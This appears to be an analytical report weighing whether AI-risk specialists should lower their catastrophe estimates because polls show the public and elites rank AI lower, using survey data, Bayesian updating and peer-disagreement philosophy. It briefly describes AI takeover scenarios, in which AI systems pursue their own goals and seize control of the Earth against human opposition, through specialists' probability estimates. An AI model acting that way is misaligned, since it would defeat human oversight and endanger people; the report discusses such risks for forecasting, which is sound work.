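# Should AI Risk Specialists Lower Their Estimates Because the Public Ranks AI Low?

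## The disagreement and the argument built on it

People who work mainly on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) tend to rank it at or near the top of the threats to humanity. In polls, ordinary adults have ranked it lower. So have many leaders in business, government and academia, at least when considering only the next couple of years. Does the fact that so many people worry less give the specialists a reason to lower their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and if so, by how much?

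In this report, specialists are people who work on AI risk. Some are also AI researchers, who build or study AI systems, but most AI researchers work on other problems. The broad elites are leaders and experts from many fields who answer surveys by organizations like the World Economic Forum, and few of them study AI risk.

### What specialists estimate

Specialists often give their estimates as p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), notes that some people mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A percentage is hard to use unless it specifies an event and a deadline.

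The largest recent set of specialist figures comes from the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which reports the answers of 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning extinction or a loss from which humanity never recovers.) Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

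The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count. The median respondent would therefore give AI alone at most 25%. That figure also combines two different outcomes, extinction and permanent disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant additional possibility.

Individual specialists have been more specific. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His number is smaller than the survey's median, but his claim is much stronger because it is specifically about AI causing human extinction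 within ten years.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave two estimates of the risk of an AI takeover in November 2026. In a Toronto lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, though he hopes that governments will slow it and that the true figure is lower. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control the Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would have about as much chance as a private citizen against the US military. Many people might die, but the definition does not require extinction. A few days later, in an interview released as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described the risk of takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and as significantly higher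 if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them down.

An exchange beneath the survey shows how much the choice of event matters. A commenter who posts as Buck put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, on what would follow. Greenblatt guessed that if AI took over, about half of living people would die in expectation, and that literal extinction within 300 years was around 25% likely. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% chance of a takeover in the coming decade that ends in extinction. The same beliefs can therefore give an answer of 35% or 9%, depending on the question, and a reader who saw only the two numbers might think they came from people who disagreed.

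Two better-known estimates are less precise, and neither comes from a specialist in the strict sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeats that figure without a deadline. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a one-in-ten chance of extinction was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), which also gives no deadline.

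The public ranks AI lower. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to pick up to three causes of human extinction they thought most likely. AI came fifth, picked by 16%, compared with 55% for nuclear war.

Hinton has also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports. If he is right, specialists should be very unsure of their estimates and revise them readily when evidence arrives. But uncertainty alone is no reason to lower the estimates rather than raise them, so the case for lowering them needs a further argument.

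### The argument for lowering the estimates

The argument has four premises.

1. The public and broad elites rank AI low among threats to humanity.
2. A low ranking expresses a low credence in AI catastrophe, credence being how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%.
3. The judgment of the public and broad elites carries information about the risk that specialists have not already used.
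4. The way people enter the field, and the way its members talk to one another, inflates specialists' own figures.

Therefore specialists should lower their estimates.

Premise 1 was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. By the autumn of 2026, 73% of respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that Americans feared AI's effects on politics or the economy more than climate change. It is also hard to say where broad elites stand, because the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th over two years but fifth over ten.

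Premise 2 is about what people mean by their answers. Someone who gave AI a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and gave nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change 15% each, would leave AI out of their top three risks. That person agrees with many specialists about AI but disagrees with them about the other risks. If enough respondents are like this, the rankings aren't evidence that the public and specialists disagree about AI.

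Premise 3 treats the outsiders' different view as evidence, which it is only if it reflects something real about the risk that the specialists have not already taken into account. That might be an accurate sense of how often predicted disasters do not happen.

Premise 4 concerns only the specialists. According to the survey's write-up, its respondents are a self-selected group, likely to lean towards people who had already concluded that the risk deserves attention. One commenter described an "echo chamber" effect in which organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, have them read memos by prominent members of the same circle, poll them, and then report that the leaders of the field agree. A person who ran the survey replied that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos, and that the effect was real but smaller than the critic supposed. The complaint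 was mostly about the survey's findings on priorities, but the same effect could also raise the specialists' probability estimates.

Other pressures may lead specialists to understate the risk. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible and express more fear in private. Critics suspect the companies of playing up the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would suit them. Axios reports both views. Premise 4 requires the upward pressures to outweigh the downward ones.

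Premises 3 and 4 are independent, so refuting one does not refute the other. Suppose specialists had entered their field by lottery and argued with complete openness. Premise 4 would be false, but the public might still know something the specialists had missed. In that case premise 3, together with premises 1 and 2, would support lowering the specialists' estimates somewhat. Now suppose the public knew nothing about AI. Premise 3 would be false, but if only people already frightened of AI had entered the field, the specialists' average estimate would still be too high. Premise 4 would justify correcting it even if nobody had ever polled the public. Anyone who accepts both premises should check that they are not correcting twice for the same error.

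### Credence, odds and updating

To update is to change a credence in response to evidence. A second medical opinion illustrates the arithmetic. A patient has a sore knee, and half of patients with a knee like this one turn out to have a torn ligament, so the patient's credence in a tear starts at 50%. A credence can also be written as odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 80% is 4 to 1, and 25% is 1 to 3.

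A doctor examines the knee and reports a tear. This doctor spots 80% of real tears, and wrongly reports one in 20% of sound knees. The report is therefore four times as probable if the ligament is torn as it is if the ligament is sound. That figure of four is the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is short:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds go from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, and the patient's credence rises to 80%.

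Now a second, equally skilled doctor examines the knee separately and finds no tear. The probability of that finding is 20% if the ligament is torn and 80% if it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is one quarter. Multiplying the odds of 4 to 1 by one quarter returns them to 1 to 1, and the patient's credence in a tear falls back to 50%. The patient can work this out without deciding which doctor is right, by using how probable each doctor's finding was if the ligament was torn and if it was sound.

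Suppose instead that the patient hears "it's probably nothing" from a neighbour who says that to everyone with a sore knee. The neighbour was equally likely to say it whether the ligament was torn or sound, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The credence should stay where it was, however firmly the neighbour speaks and even if a hundred such neighbours agree. Much of the dispute over premise 3 is about whether the public, on the subject of AI, is more like the second doctor or the neighbour.

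There are cases in between. If the second doctor only looked at the same blurred scan as the first, the two opinions share a source of error, and multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would count one piece of evidence twice. The same caution applies to agreement among specialists who have all read the same few texts.

Premise 4 corresponds to a different case, in which the patient learns that the first doctor reports tears too freely, in 40% of sound knees rather than 20%. The likelihood ratio of that doctor's report then drops from four to two, and the credence it supports drops from 80% to 67%, even without a second doctor. If a second doctor also examined the knee separately and found it sound, the odds of a tear become two times one quarter, or 1 to 2, and the credence is 33%. Either correction alone lowers the credence, and the two together lower it further.

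The same likelihood ratio also shifts different starting points by different amounts. As an illustration, a ratio of one half lowers a credence of 50% to 33%, one of 25% to 14%, and one of 10% to about 5%. None of these results is close to zero. Lowering a credence from 25% to 1% would take a ratio of about 1 to 33, meaning that the public's opinion would have to be 33 times as probable in a world where catastrophe is not coming as in one where it is.

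A knee ligament is already either torn or intact, but whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on what people do next. Public opinion can be evidence about that risk only by tracking the things that make a catastrophe more or less likely, such as how hard advanced AI will be to control. It can also change the risk. If voters grew alarmed and governments slowed development, the risk Christiano estimated would fall, but that wouldn't show his original estimate was wrong. A public that ranks AI low would, if anything, raise the risk, because it puts less pressure on anyone to slow development.

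### Believing and deciding

The argument concerns what to believe about the risk. People often confuse that question with what to do about the risk and what a democracy may impose on its citizens because of it.

The patient with the knee can easily separate how likely a tear is from what to do about it. With the same 50% credence in a torn ligament, a professional footballer might choose surgery and an office worker might rest at home. Neither has misjudged the probability, because they differ in what is at stake and what they would lose by waiting. The specialists' answers also separate probability from priority. Those who gave a median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment leaned very slightly towards spending fewer of their community's resources on takeover by misaligned AI, and clearly towards spending more on the danger of people using AI to seize power. Respondents with longer timelines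 accounted for almost all of the lean towards spending less on misaligned AI. The question was where the next unit of effort should go, which depends on what others already fund and what further work could achieve.

Confusing what to believe with what to do can distort the argument in either direction. Axios writes that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear a safety alarm, because almost nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. That difference may be a reason to phrase an estimate carefully, but it is not a reason to lower it. The fact that a 10% risk would be intolerable in an aircraft also does not make the estimate better supported.

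What a democracy may impose depends on consent and authority. A surgeon who is certain about the ligament still may not operate on a patient who refuses. Similarly, specialists could be right about the risk and still have no right to impose a remedy that voters reject. Voters could also be entitled to a remedy for a danger that specialists had overstated. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could favour such standards to protect jobs, privacy or elections, so the 86% cannot be used as an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

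## What public and elite rankings of AI measure

Opinion polls can test the argument's first two premises, that the public and broad elites rank AI low and that ranking it low means assigning it a low probability. A ranking orders threats by worry, importance or likelihood, without giving a probability for any of them. Most polls about AI and extinction ask for a ranking or a level of concern. A few ask for a number, but the answers depend greatly on the answer format.

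### AI on lists of extinction threats

The best support for premise 1 is the YouGov poll of August 2025, in which AI ranked fifth of eleven listed causes of extinction. Nuclear war ranked first, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence", at 16%, was about level with volcanoes and tsunamis (15%) and not far ahead of a religious apocalypse (12%) and the bees dying out (11%). The question didn't specify a time period, and an asteroid is a more sensible answer for the next million years than for this century, so some respondents were probably thinking about a much longer period than specialists usually do.

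The limit of three choices cannot fully explain AI's low place in YouGov's results. Some respondents may have left AI out only because three other threats seemed likelier. But the percentages for all the causes add up to about 208%, so the average respondent made about two choices of the three allowed. Even allowing for the 10% who answered "don't know", at least three in ten respondents must have picked at least one cause but left a choice unused. They could have added AI without dropping anything else, and many of them did not.

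This seems to be partly because climate change comes first for so many Democrats, who probably name AI less often as a result. In the same poll, 56% of Democrats and only 12% of Republicans chose climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, found a similar pattern when it asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 to pick the single most likely cause of extinction. Nuclear war got 42%, a pandemic 8% and AI 4%, the lowest share of the five specific threats on offer. AI's share was about 3% among Democrats and 6% among Republicans, and Rethink Priorities thought that some Republicans who did not choose climate change had shifted to AI. When asked about AI alone, the two sides were about equally worried. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's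 *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

A fixed list also reminds people of threats they might not have thought of. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) used no list. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to make humanity extinct in the next 100 years. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). AI was named by 9%, whereas 17% of Britons had picked it from a YouGov list the year before. Other threats tended to score higher without a list, partly because almost everyone filled in all three blanks. Climate change, for instance, had scored 38% in the YouGov survey.

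Elsey and Moss suggest two possible reasons why AI was an exception. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly. The 2023 Rethink Priorities poll provides a little evidence for the second reason. Respondents' median guess was that 13% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, while 9% of respondents thought so themselves when asked. They may have slightly understated their own belief, or they may just have overestimated everyone else's. Whichever of Elsey and Moss's reasons is right, an open question mostly measures salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind or how often people name it as a priority.

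YouGov first asked Britons to choose up to three causes of extinction in 2016, and 5% chose AI (YouGov, 2023). The share was 7% in February 2022 and reached 17% by mid-2023, after the spread of ChatGPT and a public statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Nuclear war remained far ahead at 55%. AI was the only cause whose share rose over those 15 months, yet the share of people who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at about 10%. People seem to have moved AI up the list without becoming more pessimistic overall. After a week of warnings about AI in September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a further rise in concern.

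### What changed in 2026

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies public awareness of these risks, has collected the longest series of answers to an open question in the United States. It recruits 300 American adults at a time through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asks them to list, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts how many people mention AI, robots or computers in any of their answers.

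| Date of survey | Share naming AI |
| --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

With 300 people, sampling error on the last two figures is about five points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a ten-point rise in eight months. The Observatory doesn't find the 34% very meaningful, because some participants answer carelessly or contradict themselves. The trend is more reliable, since careless answers should have affected every round. But the 34% doesn't show whether AI now ranks above pandemics or climate change.

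Chapman University's annual fear survey does give ranks. According to Marketplace, the 2026 edition, which used data from the spring, put AI "harming the political process" third, behind corrupt officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy came seventh. No AI fear had made the top ten before. Fears of AI harming the environment, replacing workers and damaging personal relationships ranked lower, but still in the top 25.

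Some of this change may come from the questionnaire. *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025) lists only one item under artificial intelligence, which is about AI replacing people at work. So the two AI fears that reached the top ten in 2026 appear to be new questions, and Americans might have ranked them high in 2025 if asked. A small change in opinion can also move an item several places, because the 2025 results were close together. That year, 49.2% were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing workers, compared with 52.7% for the tenth-ranked fear and 58.9% for the second, so the fears ranked second through tenth were all within about six points of each other.

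Chapman's results refute the claim that Americans rank AI low among their fears in general, but they don't show how Americans rank it as a threat to survival. A person can fear AI's effect on elections and still find the idea that it could cause extinction absurd.

Two polls in September 2026 asked about survival directly. The 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll consisted of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Because the question said "potentially", someone who put the chance at 1% could honestly say they were very concerned. Respondents also differed from many specialists about where the danger lies. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Specialists also worry about misuse, but many of their highest estimates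 concern AI systems that pursue their own goals.

The other poll asked how large the risk was. Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The median respondent chose "moderate", but one person might use that word for a 5% chance and another for 50%, and "eventually" sets no deadline. Both polls followed public warnings from people in the industry, so some respondents may have been repeating what they had just heard.

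Concern also rose unevenly. Between 2023 and 2026, YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity grew from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In the 18–21 September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The hazard is the same for both parties, so politics or different sources of news must explain much of the gap.

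General unease about AI has not risen in step with worry about extinction. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then barely moved and was 52% again in June 2026. Over roughly the same three years, the share naming AI in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys nearly tripled. Pew's survey came before the September warnings, which may account for a little of the difference, but a poll about AI in daily life is still a poor substitute for one about extinction.

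### The World Economic Forum's rankings

Broad elites rank AI differently depending on the period they are asked about. The World Economic Forum published its latest ranking in January 2026, before that year's polls showed how far American opinion had moved. The Forum placed AI 30th over two years, fifth over ten, and eighth on a separate list for 2026 alone.

The Forum's lists rank AI eighth for 2026 and 30th for the next two years, but they measure different things. The 2026 list counts how many respondents selected each risk as the top one, and 4% selected AI. The longer-term lists use a severity score. A few very worried respondents can put a risk in the top ten for 2026, but its severity score also depends on everyone who thinks the risk is mild.

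The Forum attributes the 30th place to respondents seeing AI risks as still fairly distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The second possibility is another kind of crowding out. Over two years, misinformation and disinformation ranked second and cyber insecurity ranked sixth. A respondent who expected AI to make both much worse could record that worry without giving "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" a high score. If the Forum had moved AI-generated propaganda into the AI category, AI would probably have ranked higher even if respondents' beliefs were the same.

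Over ten years, only extreme weather, biodiversity loss, changes to Earth systems and misinformation ranked above AI. AI's severity score also rose more than almost any other risk's between the two-year and ten-year lists. The ten-year list is more relevant to specialists' estimates, which usually cover the next decade or the period up to 2100. A specialist who expects little direct harm before 2028 and a great deal afterwards could agree with AI's place on both of the Forum's lists.

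The Forum's survey contains one sign that elites are calmer about technology than about other matters. For technological risks, 32% of respondents expected the next two years to be calm or stable. The figure fell to 18% for the next ten years, but technology was still the category with the most optimists. This modestly supports premise 1, though the category covers all technology, not only AI.

AI's fifth-place ranking doesn't show that elites share the specialists' fears either. The Forum's respondents were rating severity, and they put extreme weather first, which few people would name as the most likely cause of human extinction. Someone could rate AI as severe because of lost jobs or unstable markets. The ranking is compatible with respondents thinking extinction from AI is quite likely or almost impossible.

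### When rank, salience and credence come apart

The clearest evidence against premise 2 comes from a poll that asked the same people about both likelihood and priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

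By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected AI to cause human extinction and named AI as a top issue. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect 6% of 27%, which is also about 2%. As far as these rounded numbers can show, people who thought AI would probably end humanity were no more likely than other voters to treat it as a political priority, so a voter's list of top issues was almost useless for inferring their credence.

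One possible explanation, from Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and a colleague, is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Voters do believe in it, but rent and medical bills are more pressing. Another is that many of the 27% did not seriously believe that extinction was likely. It is easy to tell a pollster that it is, and Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that surveys on so unfamiliar a subject can collect "pseudo-opinions" made up on the spot. If the first explanation is right, people rank AI low despite a high credence, and if the second is right, they may have no settled credence to measure. Premise 2 fails in both cases, because it treats the low ranking as a report of a low probability.

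Asking people how concerned they are about a risk produces a different ranking from asking how likely they think it is. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI ranked fifth by concern, with 46% at least somewhat concerned about it. When ranked by likelihood, it came above only alien invasion and a global inability to have children, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. More people thought an act of God likely (62%) than were concerned about it (42%), presumably because some believers expect the end of the world and do not dread it. Rankings of fears and priorities also depend on what people value and how urgent they think a problem is, which are separate from how probable they think it is.

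Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" can mean that an outcome is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that the respondent feels anxious. When it asked about worry in daily life, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. YouGov found that 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity, but only 43% were concerned about humanity ending from any cause. The second figure should be at least as large as the first, since AI is one of the possible causes. YouGov attributed the discrepancy to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general claim that includes it.

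Answers also depend on the deadline in the question. The YouGov question that produced the 44% figure had none. Later the same month, Rethink Priorities found that 22% thought AI extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within ten. The two polls differed in their samples and wording ("somewhat" versus "moderately"), but one would expect a large drop when a question sets a deadline instead of covering the whole future of the species.

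A few surveys have asked for a probability instead of using verbal labels. Elsey and Moss cite an earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was around 1%. The two figures differ because the answers were so spread out, with many near the bottom of the scale and half at 15% or more, some presumably much higher.

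Taken at face value, the public's estimate of 15% is surprisingly high for a group that supposedly dismisses the risk. The specialists' median of 25% covered more than extinction by AI, and some of them would have given less than 15% for extinction by AI alone. Someone relying on this survey might conclude that the public and the specialists hardly disagree, even though Americans in the same period almost never named AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

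### How the answer format changes the number

A 2022 survey gives a strong reason not to take such percentages at face value. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. According to Bridget Williams and the institute, it also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. The graduates first answered in percentages, and their median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction was 2%, between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts.

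In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". To help them, it listed ten examples of known chances, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate for the period up to 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
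| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

A 5% chance is 1 in 20, so the new format lowered the median for extinction from any cause by a factor of 750,000. It lowered the median for AI by a factor of 600,000, though nothing had happened in the world to justify either change.

Some of the percentage answers were probably too high. Most people rarely use decimals in percentages, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. That could be why 1% was the most common answer in the Rethink Priorities survey. But the "1 in X" answers may well have been too low. People see odds in that form when they read about lotteries and freak accidents, and several of the examples given to respondents were very rare events. The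 median probability given for extinction was slightly lower than that of a newborn becoming president, perhaps because many respondents looked for the least likely example on the list and went a little lower.

The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell which had the larger effect. A cleaner test would give one group the same rare events written as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group "1 in X" with only familiar events, like the roll of a die. If the first group's answers fell sharply, the examples would be the cause, and if the second group's did, the format would be.

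Other research on communicating risk makes an effect in this direction unsurprising. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a 2023 review, reports that people generally judge a risk to be less likely when they read it as a percentage than when they read it as a frequency, so 5% seems smaller than 1 in 20. Someone with a given level of concern would then give a higher probability as a percentage than as a frequency. But that research is about how readers perceive equal numbers, and it gives no reason to expect two answers from the same group to differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

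The figure of 1 in 15 million also probably doesn't reflect what the public thinks. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 18% of Americans said that the end of the human race was at least somewhat likely within the next decade. YouGov asked different people a different question, but nobody could consistently give that answer and also put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 in 15 million. More likely, most people have never settled on a probability for human extinction, and they judge what counts as a small number from the question itself.

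The ratio between the graduates' estimates changed much less from one answer format to the other than the estimates themselves did. In percentages, their median for AI was two fifths of their median for extinction from any cause, and in the other format it was half. This stability is a reason to trust relative judgments more than absolute ones. However, it is only weak evidence that the graduates saw AI as one of the main threats, and it does not show that they attributed half of all extinction risk to AI. People who consider each threat separately often give it a figure similar to the one they gave for the total, so if the institute had asked about six threats, the six answers might have added up to far more than the total.

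The follow-up did not include the superforecasters or the experts. Both groups are probably less sensitive to format, because most of the experts had thought about the risks beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even a far smaller effect would matter, since a tenfold shift would turn a specialist's 25% into 2.5%.

### What is left of the first two premises

Premise 1 is true only in a narrow form. When pollsters make people choose the most likely causes of human extinction, most Americans and Britons choose something other than AI, and usually far more choose nuclear war. The latest such poll with a fixed list of answers is from August 2025, and the Existential Risk Observatory's figures suggest that AI's share has grown since. Only 6% of American voters named AI as a top political issue in June 2026. But the American public is no longer unconcerned about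 AI as a threat to survival, and broad elites rank AI low only when asked about the next two years.

Premise 2 is weaker, because no poll yields a public credence that a specialist could use. Depending on the question format, the public's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 15%, 2% or 1 in 30 million. The first would put the public close to many specialists, while the last would mean almost total disagreement. Choosing between them would require independent evidence of which format elicits what people believe, and the polls do not provide it.

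The surveys do show that the public is divided. The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities survey was around 1%, but half of the respondents said 15% or more. In September 2026, 17% of respondents to a Public First poll said the destruction of humanity was almost certain, while more than a third did not rate the risk as even moderate. A single figure for public opinion would average over people who disagree at least as much as specialists do.

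The argument therefore has to start from a difference in rankings. Many people think nuclear war is more likely than AI to end humanity, and many specialists think the reverse. But they may disagree about the risk from nuclear war rather than the risk from AI. The polls are consistent with people giving nuclear war a 30% chance of causing extinction and AI a 15% chance. They are also consistent with people giving nuclear war a 1 in 10 million chance and AI an even smaller one.

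## Whether lay people are the specialists' peers on this question

If a better poll established that most people really do give extinction by AI a far lower probability than specialists do, how much that should bother a specialist would depend partly on how good those people are at judging the question. Philosophers have looked most closely at the case where both sides are equally good, which makes them epistemic peers. On one definition, an epistemic peer is someone you would have considered about as likely as you to be right on a question before you found out that you disagreed. Kelly (2006), who took the term from Gary Gutting, defines peers as people who have seen the same evidence and arguments and who match each other in general virtues such as intelligence and thoroughness. The two definitions usually pick out the same people, but they can give different results for specialists and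 the public.

### Two diners and a restaurant bill

The best-known example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). You and four friends agree to add a 20% tip to your restaurant bill and split the total evenly. You do the sum in your head and get $43 each, but one of your friends does the same and gets $45. You have both done this many times before, and when your answers differed, she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen concludes that you should become much less sure of $43 and treat the two answers as about equally likely. This holds even if $43 is correct, because you can make a mistake in a sum without noticing.

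Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the general rule behind this verdict, the equal weight view, which requires you to give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. In his main argument, he imagines that you and a friend you consider your equal judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the official results. If you were 70% sure that you were right about the finish each time you disagreed, then after enough disagreements you would be almost certain that your record was better than your friend's, and so that you were the better judge. But you can't learn that just by comparing your judgments with your friend's, so 70% must have been too high.

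The simplest way to apply the equal weight view to probabilities is to split the difference. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) gives the example of an agnostic whose credence in God is 50% and an atheist whose credence is 10%. Both would move to 30%. By the same rule, a specialist at 25% who met a peer at 1% would move to 13%. Splitting the difference isn't always right. If you are 92% sure of something and a peer independently reaches 91%, you should probably become more confident, because the near-agreement suggests that neither of you has made a mistake. But the rule gives a rough idea of how much is at stake, since a single dissenting peer could lower the specialist's estimate by about half.

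Kelly rejects the equal weight view. Suppose two peers share evidence that supports a credence of 20%. One arrives at 20%, and the other misreads the evidence and arrives at 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly objects that this answer depends only on the two opinions and ignores the original evidence. On his total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the evidence and the opinions, so the person who read the evidence correctly should end up between 20% and 50%.

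Someone who has reasoned correctly still has to revise their view when peers disagree. Kelly describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another. The proof is sound, but each one independently says it is not. The mathematician should become less confident, because even someone who has reasoned perfectly can rarely be certain of having done so.

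For AI risk, the choice between the two views matters less than it might seem. On Kelly's view, the original evidence outweighs peer opinion when it is very strong, as a valid proof is, and peer opinion outweighs the evidence when the evidence is slight. The arguments about AI catastrophe are nowhere near a proof, and Hinton thinks that anyone who puts a number on it is guessing. Kelly's view would entitle a specialist who had weighed those arguments perfectly to stay closer to 25%, but one who had weighed them badly would feel just as entitled. Weatherson notes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers reject it, so anyone who accepts it has a reason, by its own standard, not to be too sure of it.

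### Judging the other person without assuming you are right

Before deciding how much weight to give someone's opinion, you need to estimate how reliable that person is. Christensen's independence rule, as stated in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, requires you to assess the other person's belief without relying on the reasoning behind your own. This rules out reasoning that the answer is $43, that your friend said $45, and that she must therefore have made the mistake. Anyone could use such reasoning to dismiss any number of experts.

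Under this rule, a specialist who thinks the risk from AI is high may not call a poll respondent a poor judge just for thinking it is low. But the specialist may point out that the respondent spent only half a minute on the question, because that is a reason to be cautious about the respondent's answer whichever of them is right.

A second version of the restaurant case seems to break the rule. This time your friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Nobody in this debate thinks you should take her answer seriously, but the obvious reason for rejecting it, that a share can't be larger than the total, is also your reason for believing it is false. Christensen replies that the kind of reasoning you used is what counts. Comparing an answer with the total is a common-sense check that goes wrong much less often than mental arithmetic, and you have made that check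 while your friend almost certainly hasn't. You are not simply favouring yourself, because the same check would have made you reject $450 if it had been your own answer.

Elga explains the case differently. Before anyone did the sum, you would have said that if your friend's answer struck you as insane, she was probably the one who had gone wrong. But if she finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has been wrong about half the time in such cases, then you are equally likely to be right. Kelly thinks no special explanation is needed, because the total printed on the bill is such strong evidence that it outweighs your friend's opinion. In *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, Bogardus accepts equal weight, as Christensen and Elga do, but finds both of their explanations inadequate.

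Elga's point applies fairly well to arguments about AI. Some people find a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment absurd, and some specialists find an estimate near zero equally absurd. Each side's sense that the other is being ridiculous should carry weight only if such reactions have been reliable in similar disputes.

### A specialist and a poll respondent

The usual tests for whether an ordinary poll respondent is a specialist's peer are that the two have the same evidence, have spent similar time on it, have similar skill and are equally free from bias.

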